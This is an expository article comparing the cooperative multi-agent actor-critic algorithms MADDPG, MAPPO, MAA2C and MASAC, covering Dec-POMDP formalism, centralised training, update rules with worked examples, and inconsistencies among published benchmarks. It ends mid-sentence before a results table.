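# Fair comparison of cooperative multi-agent actor-critic algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO, MAA2C and MASAC)

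## Cooperative multi-agent learning and what a comparison measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, act in the same environment at the same time and work for a common reward. Researchers study it mostly in simulation (robots in a warehouse, particles that must spread out over landmarks, squads in the video game StarCraft) and hope to use it for traffic signals, network routing and teams of real robots.

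MADDPG, MAPPO, MAA2C and MASAC are algorithms for training a team of cooperating agents. Each extends a single-agent algorithm to many agents. MADDPG extends deep deterministic policy gradient, MAPPO extends proximal policy optimisation, MAA2C extends advantage actor-critic, and MASAC extends soft actor-critic. Papers often rank these algorithms, but the published rankings disagree, partly because "X beats Y" can mean several different things. A comparison therefore needs exact definitions of both the problem and the measurement.

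### A team with one reward

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple, here with $\Omega_i$ for the observation sets:

$$\langle I,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; T,\; R,\; \{\Omega_i\},\; O,\; H,\; \gamma \rangle$$

A warehouse makes the symbols concrete. RWARE, the Multi-Robot Warehouse, is a test environment that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, released to other researchers. Robots drive around a grid of shelves and carry the requested ones to workstations. Take a small version with two robots:

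- $I$ is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the warehouse at one moment: where each robot stands and faces, where every shelf is, who is carrying what, which shelves are on request.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to robot $i$: move forward, turn left, turn right, load or unload. Both robots act at once, so the environment receives a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, one of sixteen possible pairs.
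- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. It covers, for instance, what happens when both robots drive for the same cell.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team. Say it is 1 for each delivery of a requested shelf and 0 otherwise.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations robot $i$ can have, and $O$ gives their probabilities. In RWARE a robot observes only a 3×3 patch of grid.
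- $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps in an episode, say 200.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value.

All agents receive the same reward at each step, which makes the problem cooperative but also makes learning harder. If one robot delivers a shelf while the other blocks an aisle, both receive a reward of 1.

Each robot needs a policy, a rule that turns its own history of observations and actions into its next action. The history matters because a robot that passed a requested shelf ten steps ago no longer has that shelf in its 3×3 window. Amato notes that policies based on the latest observation alone can be arbitrarily worse, though they do well on easier tasks. The joint policy $\pi$ is the set of all the agents' policies, and the aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

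$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

Recent work keeps this formulation. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, state essentially the same objective.

Finding the best joint policy by brute force is infeasible even for toy problems. Suppose each of two robots chooses among four actions, observes one of two things after each action, and acts three times. Each robot has seven possible observation histories (one before the first action, two before the second, four before the third), so it has $4^7 = 16{,}384$ deterministic policies, and the pair has about 268 million joint policies. If each robot acts a fourth time, the pair has more than $10^{18}$. So on a task like the warehouse, nobody knows the best attainable return, and researchers judge an algorithm mainly by comparing it with other algorithms.

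### Actors, critics and extra information in training

All four algorithms train two kinds of neural network, an actor that chooses an agent's actions and a critic that estimates future return. The critic is used only during training. A centralised critic takes the global state or all the agents' observations as input, sometimes along with their actions, while each actor takes only its own agent's observations.

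One step of the simplest version goes like this. The critic puts the team's prospects at 0.40. Both robots act, nobody delivers anything, and the reward is 0. But one robot has just picked up a requested shelf, and the critic's new estimate is 0.50. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.50 - 0.40 = 0.095$$

Because the result was better than predicted, the algorithm raises the critic's earlier estimate slightly and makes both robots' latest actions more likely in that situation, even though one robot did nothing useful. Over many thousands of steps, this undeserved credit should mostly average out. The four algorithms differ in what information the critic receives and in how its estimate changes the actor.

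After training, the critic is no longer used, and each robot runs on its own actor and observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, training normally happens in a simulator, because the programmer can read the full state there. "Centralised" refers to the critic's inputs. The critic still estimates the value of the current decentralised actors, not that of a controller that sees the full state.

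CTDE is older than deep learning. Amato traces it to planning methods for Dec-POMDPs and, before those, to the team decision theory of the 1950s. He says that, as far as he knows, it has no formal definition, and he takes it to include any information or coordination in training that is unavailable at execution. Two CTDE methods can therefore have critics with quite different inputs, so a comparison between them may not give each the same information in training.

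### From training runs to a score

A training run trains the agents once from start to finish with one random seed, the number that determines the networks' starting weights and the other chance events. Its length is usually measured in environment steps, where each step is one joint action. At regular intervals, the experimenter pauses learning and runs a batch of evaluation episodes with the current actors. Exploration is usually turned off too, so each agent takes the most likely action under its policy. The run's learning curve plots the mean return of each batch against environment steps.

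Papoudakis and colleagues used five seeds and, on most of their tasks, evaluated each algorithm at 41 points per run, with 100 episodes at each point. That comes to 20,500 evaluation episodes per algorithm and task, but only five independent observations of the algorithm, because each training run counts as one. The 100 episodes at a given point all come from the same team of actors, so adding more would measure that team's performance more precisely but wouldn't show whether another seed would have produced a better or worse team.

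To compare algorithms, each learning curve has to be summarised as a number. Papoudakis and colleagues reported two such numbers, the maximum of the curve after averaging over seeds and the average over all evaluations during training. An algorithm that improves slowly but eventually reaches a high return can have a higher maximum than a faster learner but a lower average.

Algorithms train on the discounted objective $J$, but benchmarks report the plain sum of rewards over an episode, and the two can rank policies differently. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and each shelf delivered in a warehouse task earns a reward of 1. One team delivers two shelves, after 20 and 40 steps, and another delivers three, after 60, 120 and 180 steps. The first team has the higher discounted total, about 1.49 against 1.01, but the lower plain sum, 2 against 3. Castro (2025) discusses this mismatch for single-agent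 Atari games in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, and recommends that all algorithms be evaluated with the same discount, though they may train with different ones. Evaluation commonly uses no discount, in which case "return" as a score means the sum of the environment's own unscaled rewards over one episode.

### The question a ranking answers

An algorithm's score on a task is a random quantity, because another seed would have given another score. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write it as a random variable $X_{i,j}$ for algorithm $i$ on environment $j$. Each training run is one draw. If the draw is the expected return of the policy at the end of training, then comparing algorithms $a$ and $b$ on task $m$ means estimating

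$$\Delta_m(a,b) = \mathbb{E}[X_{a,m}] - \mathbb{E}[X_{b,m}]$$

where the expectation runs over the randomness of training. In words: which algorithm gets the higher expected return on this task, with this training budget and this much tuning effort?

Without the tuning clause, the question is ill-posed. Jordan, Chandak and their co-authors give the extreme case of an algorithm whose settings include every weight of its policy. Enough tuning would find the best policy before training began, so a comparison that ignored the tuning would rank this useless algorithm first. Tuning a real algorithm's amount of exploration or update size also feeds knowledge of the task into the result, only to a lesser degree.

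Expected return is also a narrow basis for comparison. Cardei and colleagues built a testbed in which agents pick jobs from a common list and sometimes pick the same one. When they added a penalty for such clashes to the training reward, the agents' coordination changed but their return on the task itself hardly did. Two warehouse teams with equal deliveries may likewise differ considerably in how often their robots get in each other's way. A ranking by return omits this difference, which would matter for some applications.

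### Isolating an update rule, or choosing a package

People estimate $\Delta$ for two different purposes, and the purposes call for different experiments.

An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of an update rule, the formula by which an algorithm changes its networks, has to hold everything else equal: network size, critic inputs, reward scaling, the code, and whether the agents share one set of weights. MAPPO and MAA2C are close to an ideal pair for this. Both train a critic on the value of the joint state, and the main difference is that MAPPO limits how far the policy may move in an update and can therefore reuse each batch of data several times. If the two run in the same code with the same networks, a gap in return has few other explanations. The effect of the update rule is much harder to isolate when comparing MADDPG with MAPPO, because they differ in several ways at once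 and some of those differences are inherent to the algorithms.

A warehouse operator wants the best complete package for the job, whether the extra deliveries come from the update rule or from a trick in the code. A comparison for the operator should therefore leave those tricks in. Each algorithm should come with its best-known settings and get the same tuning effort, within the limits of the job, such as hours of computing or access to a simulator. An operator with no money for tuning should ask which algorithm does well without it, which is the question that Jordan, Chandak and their co-authors wanted benchmarks to answer.

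Reward standardisation rescales rewards and often makes learning easier, but how it should be used in a comparison depends on the purpose. To isolate the effect of an update rule, the experimenter applies it to every algorithm or to none. To choose a package, the experimenter lets each algorithm keep it if tuning favours it. Both designs are fair, and they can have different winners. The mistake in practice is to compare tuned packages and then attribute the result to the update rule.

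The distinction has a history outside this field. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, complained that competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why, and argued for controlled experiments instead. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied this argument to reinforcement learning. They surveyed papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 91% of the empirical papers evaluated performance, while about 35% included experiments to understand how an algorithm works. Castro made much the same complaint in 2025.

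### Why published scores don't settle it

Readers can compare scores from different papers directly only if the scores are stable from paper to paper. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They annotated 75 cooperative papers from 2016 to 2022 and looked most closely at QMIX because it was the most popular algorithm, used in 35 of the papers. QMIX learns action values and has no actor. Many of the 35 papers tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles.

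Reported scores for QMIX differed widely on several SMAC maps. The annotators tried to explain the spread on one of them, MMM2. Environment version and training length accounted for some of it, but differences remained after matching both, along with any implementation and evaluation details the papers gave. Reading error can't be the main cause, because where a paper had only a plot, the annotators read the value off to within 5%. They attribute the remaining differences to unreported details of code and evaluation. Chance probably contributed too, since SMAC papers tended to use only about five training runs.

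The papers seldom give enough information for a reader to tell these causes apart. Of the 75 papers, 26 gave no measure of spread, 22 omitted the number of training runs, 55 omitted the evaluation frequency, 39 had no public code, and only one used a statistical test.

QMIX is not one of the four algorithms compared here, and the survey does not analyze MADDPG (25 papers) or MAPPO (10) as closely, but there is little reason to expect that they would fare better. Gorsane and colleagues also counted as MADDPG a variant in which the agents share weights, which they did not do in the original, and another with recurrent networks. This grouping is sensible for a count, but two papers that report results for "MADDPG" may have run quite different programs.

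*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise on 29 papers from April to December 2022. QMIX scores still varied widely except on the easy maps, and the reporting of uncertainty had not improved. By 2025, criticism also covered the choice of tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) found that many algorithms with top results on SMAC and a football simulator can fall behind standard ones on tasks without opponents, including the warehouse tasks.

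## The four algorithms and how they differ

All four algorithms repeat the same cycle. The agents act for a while, the algorithm fits the critic to a target built from the rewards, and then it uses the critic to adjust the actors. The algorithms differ most in how they make this adjustment. MAA2C and MAPPO use the critic as a baseline. They make an action more likely if the team did better than the critic predicted. In MADDPG and MASAC, the critic takes the agents' actions as inputs, so the algorithm can use the critic's gradient to find which small change in an action would raise the estimated return, and shift the actor in that direction. This difference leads to several others, including which algorithms can learn from old data.

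In the formulas, $o_i$ and $a_i$ are agent $i$'s observation and action, $s$ is the state, $r$ is the shared reward and $n$ is the number of agents. The symbol $\mathbf{x}$ is the information a critic receives about the situation, which in the simplest case is all the agents' observations concatenated.

### MAA2C

MAA2C is the simplest of the four. Its critic $V_\phi(s)$, a network with weights $\phi$, estimates the team's future return from the state alone. Papoudakis and colleagues chose the name "MAA2C" over "Central-V", which other papers use, because MAPPO's critic is also a central V.

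For each step of experience the algorithm computes a target and an advantage:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}), \qquad \hat A_t = y_t - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Training moves the critic's estimate $V_\phi(s_t)$ towards the target $y_t$ by reducing $(V_\phi(s_t) - y_t)^2$. The advantage is the $\delta$ from the earlier warehouse example, where it was 0.095. Many implementations add up several real rewards before adding the critic's estimate of the remaining return. This makes the target noisier but less dependent on a critic that is still inaccurate.

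Each actor $\pi_i$ is stochastic: it outputs a probability for every action, and the agent draws one. Over a batch of $B$ steps the actors maximise

$$L^{\text{MAA2C}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat A_t \,\log \pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$$

All agents share the same $\hat A_t$, whichever of them earned it. One update goes as follows:

1. The current actors play and fill a batch with fresh experience.
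2. The algorithm computes $y_t$ and $\hat A_t$ for every step in the batch.
3. It takes one gradient step on the critic and one on the actors.
4. It throws the batch away.

The algorithm must discard the batch because the formula averages over actions that the current policy would choose. Step 3 changes the policy, so a second step on the same data would follow an incorrect gradient. Algorithms with this restriction are called on-policy.

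Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point to two weaknesses. Gradient noise grows with the number of agents, and all the agents update their policies at once, each as if the others' policies were fixed. They illustrate the second weakness with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 2 if the choices differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each agent chooses 1 with probability 0.3, which gives the team 0.75 on average. If only one agent changes its policy, it does best by always choosing 1, which gives the team 1.1 on average, against 0.6 for always choosing 0. But if both agents always choose 1, the team gets −1. If both instead raise the probability only to 0.36, the average reward rises to 0.79. Having several learners is therefore an extra reason to limit the size of each update.

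### MAPPO

MAPPO puts such a limit on the update, which also lets it use each batch more than once. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, kept the stochastic actors and the critic on the state. For every action in the batch, MAPPO records the probability that the actor gave it at the time. As the actor changes, the algorithm tracks the ratio of new to old probability:

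$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}$$

The actors then maximise

$$L^{\text{MAPPO}} = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Yu and colleagues also add a small bonus for keeping the policy random.

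One update has these steps:

1. The current actors fill a batch, and the algorithm stores the probability of each action.
2. It computes the advantages and the critic's targets once and leaves them fixed. The target is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The advantage is a weighted sum of one-step errors, $\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$, where $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$ and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the sum looks.
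3. It goes through the whole batch several times. Each pass is an epoch, in which the algorithm recomputes the ratios and takes a gradient step on the actors and the critic.
4. It throws the batch away.

An example with one action shows how this differs from MAA2C. Suppose a robot has just picked up a requested shelf, and its actor had given that action, "load", a probability of 0.5. For simplicity, a single number $z$ controls this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so $z$ starts at 0. The advantage is 1 after the usual rescaling across the batch, and the step size is 0.5.

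The first gradient step raises $z$ to 0.25 and $p$ to 0.562 in both algorithms, because the ratio starts at 1, where the slope of $\rho\hat A$ equals the slope of $\hat A \log\pi$. MAA2C then discards the batch. MAPPO uses it again and reaches $p = 0.622$, a ratio of 1.24. This ratio is outside the clipping interval, so the two terms in the objective are 1.24 and 1.20. The objective takes the minimum, 1.20, which is a constant, so this sample contributes no gradient to the actor in the third, fourth and fifth epochs.

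| Gradient steps on the batch | MAA2C | MAPPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Reuse without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 2 | new batch | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 3 | new batch | 0.622 | 0.675 |
| 5 | new batch | 0.622 | 0.760 |

Without the clip, five passes would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.76 based on one experience. Even with the clip, the ratio can leave the interval. It ended at 1.24 because the last step started inside the interval and overshot. Other samples can push the ratio further, since they change the same network weights.

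When the advantage is negative, the slope is zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. But if a bad action has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is −1.3 and the clipped term is −1.2. The objective uses the smaller value, −1.3, so the algorithm can still lower the action's probability.

MAPPO therefore takes the same gradient step as MAA2C when it runs one epoch without splitting the batch, provided both compute the advantages and critic targets the same way. Clipping can affect the update only from the second gradient step on a batch.

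Tens of epochs are common in single-agent robot control, but Yu and colleagues found that 15 consistently gave worse policies on StarCraft maps, most clearly on the hard maps MMM2 and corridor, while 5 or 10 worked well. They recommend at most 10 epochs on difficult tasks and an $\epsilon$ below 0.2. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave more consistent results. They suggest that smaller policy changes help by making each agent's teammates more predictable. This fits how clipping works, because the limit applies to each agent separately. If ten agents each reach a ratio of 1.2, their joint action becomes about six times as likely.

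### MADDPG

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used the other method of training the actor from the critic. They were worried about noise in the kind of gradient that MAA2C uses. They argue that, for a toy team of $n$ agents with two actions each, the chance that a gradient estimated from a single sample points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^n$.

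A MADDPG actor $\mu_i$ is deterministic: for a given observation it outputs one action, such as a wheel speed. For exploration the algorithm adds random noise to that action during training. The critic $Q(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ estimates the return that follows when the agents take these particular actions now and follow their policies afterwards. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(\mathbf{x}', a'_1, \dots, a'_n), \qquad a'_j = \mu'_j(o'_j)$$

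where $\mathbf{x}'$ and $o'_j$ belong to the next step. $Q'$ and $\mu'_j$ are target networks, copies of the critic and actors that follow the originals slowly. They keep the target from jumping every time the critic changes. Each actor maximises the critic's estimate for its own action:

$$L_i^{\text{MADDPG}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, \mu_i(o_i), \dots, a_n)\,\big]$$

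The actor's gradient is, by the chain rule, the slope of $Q$ with respect to $a_i$ times the slope of the action with respect to the actor's weights. The first factor exists only if the action can change by small amounts, which is why MADDPG needs continuous actions. Lowe and colleagues used a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax for discrete actions.

The expectation is over the replay buffer $\mathcal D$, a large store of past steps. Learning from this buffer makes the algorithm off-policy. Old steps are still good evidence about $Q$ because, given the state and all agents' actions, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on which policies chose those actions. A critic that sees only the state can't use old steps as simply, since their rewards reflect choices the current actors might no longer make.

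Gogineni, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give a typical set of numbers for one update:

1. The actors play with noise added, and every step goes into a buffer that holds a million.
2. After every 100 new steps, the algorithm draws 1,024 stored steps at random.
3. It computes $y$ for each and takes a gradient step on the critic.
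4. It takes a gradient step on the actors.
5. It moves each target network 1% of the way towards its original.

With these settings, MADDPG samples each stored step about ten times per agent on average, similar to MAPPO's 5 to 15 epochs. The two algorithms differ mainly in the age of the data they reuse. MAPPO reuses only the latest batch, while MADDPG can reuse data from hundreds of thousands of steps earlier.

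The deterministic gradient doesn't coordinate the agents either. Zhong and colleagues use a game in which two agents choose real numbers and the team's reward is their product. At $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$ the reward is −1. The slope is −1 for agent 1 and +1 for agent 2, so both move towards zero. With a step size of 0.5 they reach 0.5 and −0.5, and the reward improves to −0.25. With a step size of 3 they overshoot to −2 and 2, and the reward falls to −4.

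MADDPG also has variants. The original gives each agent its own critic so that agents can have different rewards. With a shared reward, all the critics estimate the same quantity, and Amato assumes a single critic in the cooperative case. To update agent $i$, the original takes the other agents' actions from the buffer, while Zhong and colleagues write the same objective with the actions the other agents' current policies would choose. In 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* described MADDPG as no longer widely used, because newer methods such as MAPPO often do better.

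### MASAC

MASAC has no founding paper that everyone cites, but its single-agent parent does. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, changed the objective itself. A soft actor-critic (SAC) agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The measure of randomness is entropy, $\mathcal H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[-\log \pi(a)]$, which is 0 for an actor that always picks the same discrete action and about 1.61 for one that picks evenly among five. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the team version as

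$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(r_t + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal H\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

They condition each policy on the full state for the theory. In decentralised execution the actor sees only $o_i$.

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective rewards randomness. Suppose one agent has two actions with estimated values 1.0 and 0.9. The best policy under this objective makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. The agent then picks the better action almost always at $\alpha = 0.01$, 73% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 52% of the time at $\alpha = 1$. These percentages also depend on the scale of the reward, because $Q$ grows with it.

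The usual MASAC takes its critics and data from MADDPG and everything soft from SAC. Its actors are stochastic, and it trains two centralised critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, towards a common target:

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{k=1,2} Q'_k(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{a}') - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_i(a'_i \mid o'_i)\right), \qquad a'_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o'_i)$$

Taking the smaller of the two estimates counters a known bias. An actor that climbs its critic's slope finds the places where the critic is too optimistic, and two critics seldom err upwards at the same place. Each actor maximises

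$$L_i^{\text{MASAC}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{k=1,2} Q_k(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n) - \alpha \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\Big], \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$$

For continuous actions, the actor outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the algorithm computes the action from these and a random number. The action is then a differentiable function of the actor's weights, so the algorithm can update them using the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action, as MADDPG does.

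An update follows the order in Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the second SAC paper:

1. The actors sample actions, and each step goes into the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws stored steps at random, samples next actions from the current actors, and takes a gradient step on both critics.
3. It samples new actions for the stored observations and takes a gradient step on the actors.
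4. It adjusts $\alpha$, upwards if the policy's entropy is below a preset goal and downwards if it is above.
5. It moves the target critics slightly towards the critics.

The first SAC paper does not include step 4. It fixed the temperature and trained an additional network for $V$. A paper that describes its MASAC as "based on SAC" could mean this version or the later one. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a comparison on dual-arm space robots, uses the later version, with two critics and automatic temperature tuning. Gogineni and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.05.

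MAPPO also has a randomness bonus, but it has a narrower effect than MASAC's. MAPPO adds the bonus only to the actor's objective, for the observations in the batch. MASAC also includes it in the critic's target, so agents gain from reaching situations where several actions remain good.

Liu and colleagues show how this can help in a game where two agents receive a reward of 5, 10 or 20 if they both choose A, B or C, respectively. If both agents start with a 60% preference for A, MAPPO with exact calculation settles on A. An agent that switches while the other stays with A lowers the reward, so the agents soon stop trying B and C. The paper's own maximum-entropy algorithm, HASAC, reached C. Unlike MASAC, HASAC updates the agents one after another, but the example shows why an entropy bonus can change which solution a team reaches.

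### What changes from one algorithm to another

Set side by side, the algorithms differ as follows:

| | MAA2C | MAPPO | MADDPG | MASAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | On-policy | On-policy | Off-policy | Off-policy |
| Reuse | One step per batch | Several epochs per batch | Replay buffer | Replay buffer |
| Critic | $V$ of the state | $V$ of the state | $Q$ of observations and joint action | Two such $Q$ critics |
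| Actor | Stochastic | Stochastic | Deterministic | Stochastic |
| What moves the actor | Advantage | Advantage, with clipped ratio | Slope of $Q$ | Slope of $Q$, plus entropy |
| Exploration | Sampled actions | Sampled actions | Added noise | Sampled actions, with entropy bonus |
| Native actions | Discrete or continuous | Discrete or continuous | Continuous | Continuous, with discrete versions |

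In their basic forms, MAA2C and MAPPO differ only in what they do with a batch after the first gradient step, so comparing them comes close to testing a single factor. MAPPO usually also includes extras, such as the longer advantage sum and a clipped critic loss, but an experimenter can give these to both algorithms or to neither. The remaining difference still has two parts, the repeated epochs and the clipping. Separating their effects requires a third arm that reuses the batch without clipping, as in the last column of the worked example.

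MADDPG and MAPPO differ in every row of the table. If MAPPO scores higher, the cause could be more recent training data, better exploration, an action space that suits it, or a critic that learns $V$, which is easier to learn than $Q$. Weight sharing, which is usual in MAPPO, is easy to equalise. Most of the other differences are hard to equalise because a deterministic actor needs a critic that takes actions as inputs.

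MASAC and MADDPG are more alike. Both use a replay buffer and the same type of critic, but they differ in the actor, the entropy bonus and the number of critics. MATD3, which falls between them, is MADDPG with two critics, noise on the target actions and less frequent actor updates. If MATD3 makes up most of the performance gap between MADDPG and MASAC, the entropy bonus is probably not the main reason for MASAC's lead.

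EPyMARL, the code library that Papoudakis and colleagues released, has MADDPG, MAA2C and MAPPO but no MASAC. BenchMARL (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) has MADDPG, MAPPO and MASAC but no MAA2C. To compare all four using these libraries as their papers describe them, an experimenter has to implement the missing algorithm or mix results from two codebases.

### One name, several programs

The algorithms' names don't always show some of these differences. Yu and colleagues use the name MAPPO when the critic gets centralised information, and IPPO (independent PPO) when it gets only the agent's own observation. In their football experiments, each agent's own observation already describes the whole state, so the two algorithms are the same. They labelled those results "MAPPO" for consistency, but the scores aren't evidence for centralised critics.

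The name "MAPPO" covers different critic designs, even when the critic is global. Papoudakis and colleagues describe one value function of the joint state. In StarCraft, Yu and colleagues added each agent's own observation to the state, so the critic can give two agents different values at the same moment. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes MAPPO as learning a separate critic for every agent.

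The name "MASAC" is even less precisely defined. Bettini and colleagues describe theirs as a novel implementation that adapts SAC by giving the critic full observability. Gogineni and colleagues cite the first SAC paper as the source of MASAC, although that paper covers only a single agent. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits MASAC to Iqbal and Sha.

Recent applications often use the centralised form. *Coupling Smoothed Particle Hydrodynamics with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Control* (2026), on wave-energy devices, gives the critics the joint action and keeps each policy decentralised. *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (July 2026), on drones, does the same and also has all agents share one actor.

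In the same month, Bapoo and Nyirenda (2026), in *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning*, used the name for a different design, in which agents have separate actors and critics and share only a replay buffer. No critic receives joint observations or joint actions. The two test tasks, Platform and Goal, have parameterised actions, which combine a discrete choice (such as a type of move) with continuous settings for it. Both tasks accept one action per step, so the program merges the actions proposed by three, five or ten agents into one.

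This MASAC scored almost the same as single-agent SAC over ten training runs per configuration. On Goal, the average return was −8.20 for SAC and between −8.27 and −8.19 for MASAC, depending on the number of agents. On Platform, it was 0.143 for SAC and 0.145 or 0.146 for MASAC. Of the three methods extended in this way, only Greedy Actor-Critic clearly improved, from −8.55 to −7.89 on Goal with five agents. The significance tests compare only the multi-agent versions with one another, so the small differences between MASAC and SAC remain untested.

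Bapoo and Nyirenda say that their method does not use centralised training with decentralised execution, and they leave a centralised critic to future work. Their background section, however, describes MASAC as a centralised-training algorithm, so a reader who skims the paper could easily mistake their scores for those of a centralised MASAC. Their result comes from several learners pooling experience on a single-agent task, so it is not evidence about whether centralised soft critics help a team of robots that act side by side.

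## What published comparisons found, and where they disagree

Much of the evidence on how these algorithms compare comes from three benchmark studies, none of which included all four. Papoudakis and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) left out MASAC, Bettini and colleagues (2023) left out MAA2C, and Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) left out both MADDPG and MASAC.

The results are hard to reconcile on two points. MADDPG scored near the bottom in the 2021 experiments but in the top group in the 2023 experiments. MAA2C and MAPPO are closely related, yet each outperforms the other by a wide margin on some tasks.

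### Three designs

Papoudakis and colleagues used 25 tasks in which all agents receive the same reward. Nineteen come from the robot warehouse, the StarCraft battles of SMAC, Level-Based Foraging and the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. In foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and some items are too heavy for one agent to pick up. In the particle tasks, the agents are points that move around a plane and have to cover landmarks, chase a target or guide each other. The other six tasks are small matrix games with 25 rounds. In each round, two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the payoff from a table.

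Bettini and colleagues used three tasks (Navigation, Sampling and Balance) from VMAS, a two-dimensional simulator for teams of robots. They ran these experiments mainly to confirm that the algorithms in their new library worked and to give other researchers reference results.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suspected that researchers had tuned their algorithms to StarCraft and football, so they chose 21 tasks without opponents. Some are harder versions of the foraging, warehouse and landmark tasks. The new ones include Overcooked, where cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups, and Pressure Plate, where an agent must stand on a plate to open a door for the others. Three more are games with image observations. The code is PyMARLzoo+, an extension of EPyMARL.

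| Code library | EPyMARL | BenchMARL | PyMARLzoo+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the four algorithms | MADDPG, MAA2C, MAPPO | MADDPG, MAPPO, MASAC | MAA2C, MAPPO |
| All algorithms | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Tasks | 25 | 3 | 21 |
| Actions | Discrete | Continuous, but discrete for Q-learning | Discrete |
| Training runs per algorithm and task | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Settings for MAPPO | Tuned on one task per environment | Tuned for VMAS | EPyMARL's defaults |
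| Main score | Peak of the learning curve averaged over runs | Interquartile mean of returns | Average of the runs' best late policies |
| Intervals | 95% | 95% | 75% |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, so a single very good or very bad run has little influence on it.

### MADDPG, near the bottom and in the top group

The six matrix games hardly separate the algorithms. Five of them are versions of one game, in which the best joint action pays 10 per step, a safe one pays 2, and a failed attempt at the best one costs a penalty. With no penalty, all nine algorithms found the best action. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine settled for the safe one and earned about 50 over the 25 steps. The evidence is therefore in the other 19 tasks, and on every one of them MADDPG scored below both MAA2C and MAPPO. These are six of the results, with 95% confidence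 intervals:

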